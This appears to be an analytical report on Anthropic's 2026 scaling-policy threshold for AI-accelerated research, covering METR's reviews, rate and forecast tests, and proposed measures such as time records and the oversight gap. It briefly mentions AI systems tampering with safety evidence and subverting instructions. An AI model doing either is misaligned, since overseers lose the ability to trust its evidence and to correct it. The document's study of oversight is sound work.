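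The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this point should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them. It should also show that the models have no dangerous goals, while allowing for possible tampering with the evidence by AI systems. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, prefers this honesty to promises that a company would not keep, but warns that competitors may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

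### From February to November 2026

Anthropic began the year with a different threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new threshold was two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year.

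Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly for the question of gradual automation, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

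According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026), but with noticeably less confidence now that the best task-based tests had saturated. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but considered AI a key reason the faster pace had continued.

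In November METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk, even if they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested that calling the acceleration "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two. Only the second description places the acceleration below the threshold.

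Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks, mostly in the documents for its stock-market listing:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice a significant acceleration only after the event |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | It did not consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
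| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Anthropic's research can hardly have changed much between 2 and 10 November, but the company changed its judgement about a trend that had been building for months.

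Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold, but Anthropic has not said that any particular model is over it. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. If it is heavily redacted, the company could argue either way about whether the policy's wording requires the review, though its list of plans for this threshold also mentions outside review.

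On 30 November Anthropic went further than that list. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models for its own research, where the feedback loop occurs.

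### Skill, rate and expectation

A model can pass a skill test while research barely speeds up. Suppose an AI could do every research job at Anthropic at the same speed as the staff, but at five times the cost. It would pass the company's skill test, but Anthropic would have little reason to use it instead of people. Even if the AI were cheap, a shortage of chips might soon limit how much it sped up research. In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic declared its rate test met because of its overall pace and the models it expected to build, although it said its newest model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

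A rate test is closer to what people worry about, but its result comes late. Anthropic can only score a model once it exists, and by then the research behind it is months old. If it takes six months to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

When a company acts on a 2x speed-up threshold also depends on whether it must show that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. If future intervals are proportionally as wide as the one around METR's 1.9x estimate (1.5x to 2.8x), a company that waits until the whole interval is above 2x will act when the estimate reaches about 2.5x. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out a 2x speed-up will do so at about 1.4x. If the part of the speed-up above 1x doubles every 3.3 months, as AI's estimated contribution did between May and November, the second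 company will act about seven months before the first.

The February policy's baseline of 2018–2024 means that the speed-up from reasoning models counts towards the doubling, although human researchers caused it. If that speed-up was 1.5-fold, AI would only have to increase the pace by another third. The July policy avoids this by using the fastest earlier pace as the baseline. But Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which Brinsa notes may make the later increase look larger than it was.

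The July policy also requires a comparison with what Anthropic would have achieved in the same period without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, as METR guessed, progress without it would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace. Taken literally, the rule requires twice that, or 2.4 times the earlier pace, and observed progress in October did not meet it. Cotra used the same estimate but compared the new pace only with the fastest earlier one, and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

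An expectation test avoids the delay, which is an advantage when, as Anthropic wrote in its filing, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". But the policy does not specify how soon or how likely the doubling must be. Anyone who believed AI 2027's forecast in 2025 already expected more than a doubling within two years.

Relying on forecasts also leaves outsiders with little to check. Anthropic has not named the future models it has in mind or published how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decisions on risk reports, so the people who judge the forecasts also run the company that would pay for the precautions. Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have waited, but a less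 careful company could lower its forecast slightly to stay below the threshold.

### Measures that would show a gradual rise

Much of this trouble comes from compressing a trend into a yes or no. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed in March that companies track a range of measures over time. None of them follows automation perfectly, but they have different weaknesses, so together they give a better picture. These seem the most relevant to a gradual rise:

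| Measure | Sign of gradual automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Hours move from coding to planning and checking | Staff have to record their time |
| How the company divides its compute | More goes to AI agents and experiments | Companies keep it secret |
| Capital's share of research spending | Spending on compute grows faster than pay | The share was already rising |
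| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI has a part in more of them | Someone has to define "high-stakes" |
| Lists of what AI may do | AI gets permission for more actions | AI may not use every permission |
| Number of researchers | Staff grows more slowly than output | Hiring also depends on money and ambition |

Time records would be especially useful because Kwa's calculation for Anthropic did not establish whether researchers now spend 17% or 83% of their time on coding. Records from before and after the speedup would narrow this down and help predict the effect of even faster coding. A history of experiment compute would help settle how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI and how much from extra chips, on which Tadepalli and METR disagree.

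Other measures on the list are less suited to tracking gradual change. Tests of research skill saturate, and trials that compare people with and without AI need participants willing to work without it. Cases of AI subverting its instructions could be very important, but a company might see none for a year and then several in a month.

Chan and colleagues also want to track the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, and people who no longer do the work get worse at spotting errors. It could also narrow the gap, because researchers would have more time for checking and AI agents leave detailed logs. The company would have a reason to act if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, even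 if neither measure had reached a set threshold.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside researchers estimate compute use and staff numbers from public sources. Anthropic has made a start with its September measures, which cover how compute is allocated, how well people oversee AI agents, and the share of research that Claude leads. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

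Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. For example, a company could start keeping full logs when AI leads a tenth of its research and bring in outside reviewers at a quarter. Each threshold would be as arbitrary as a doubling, but a mistake about any one of them would matter less.
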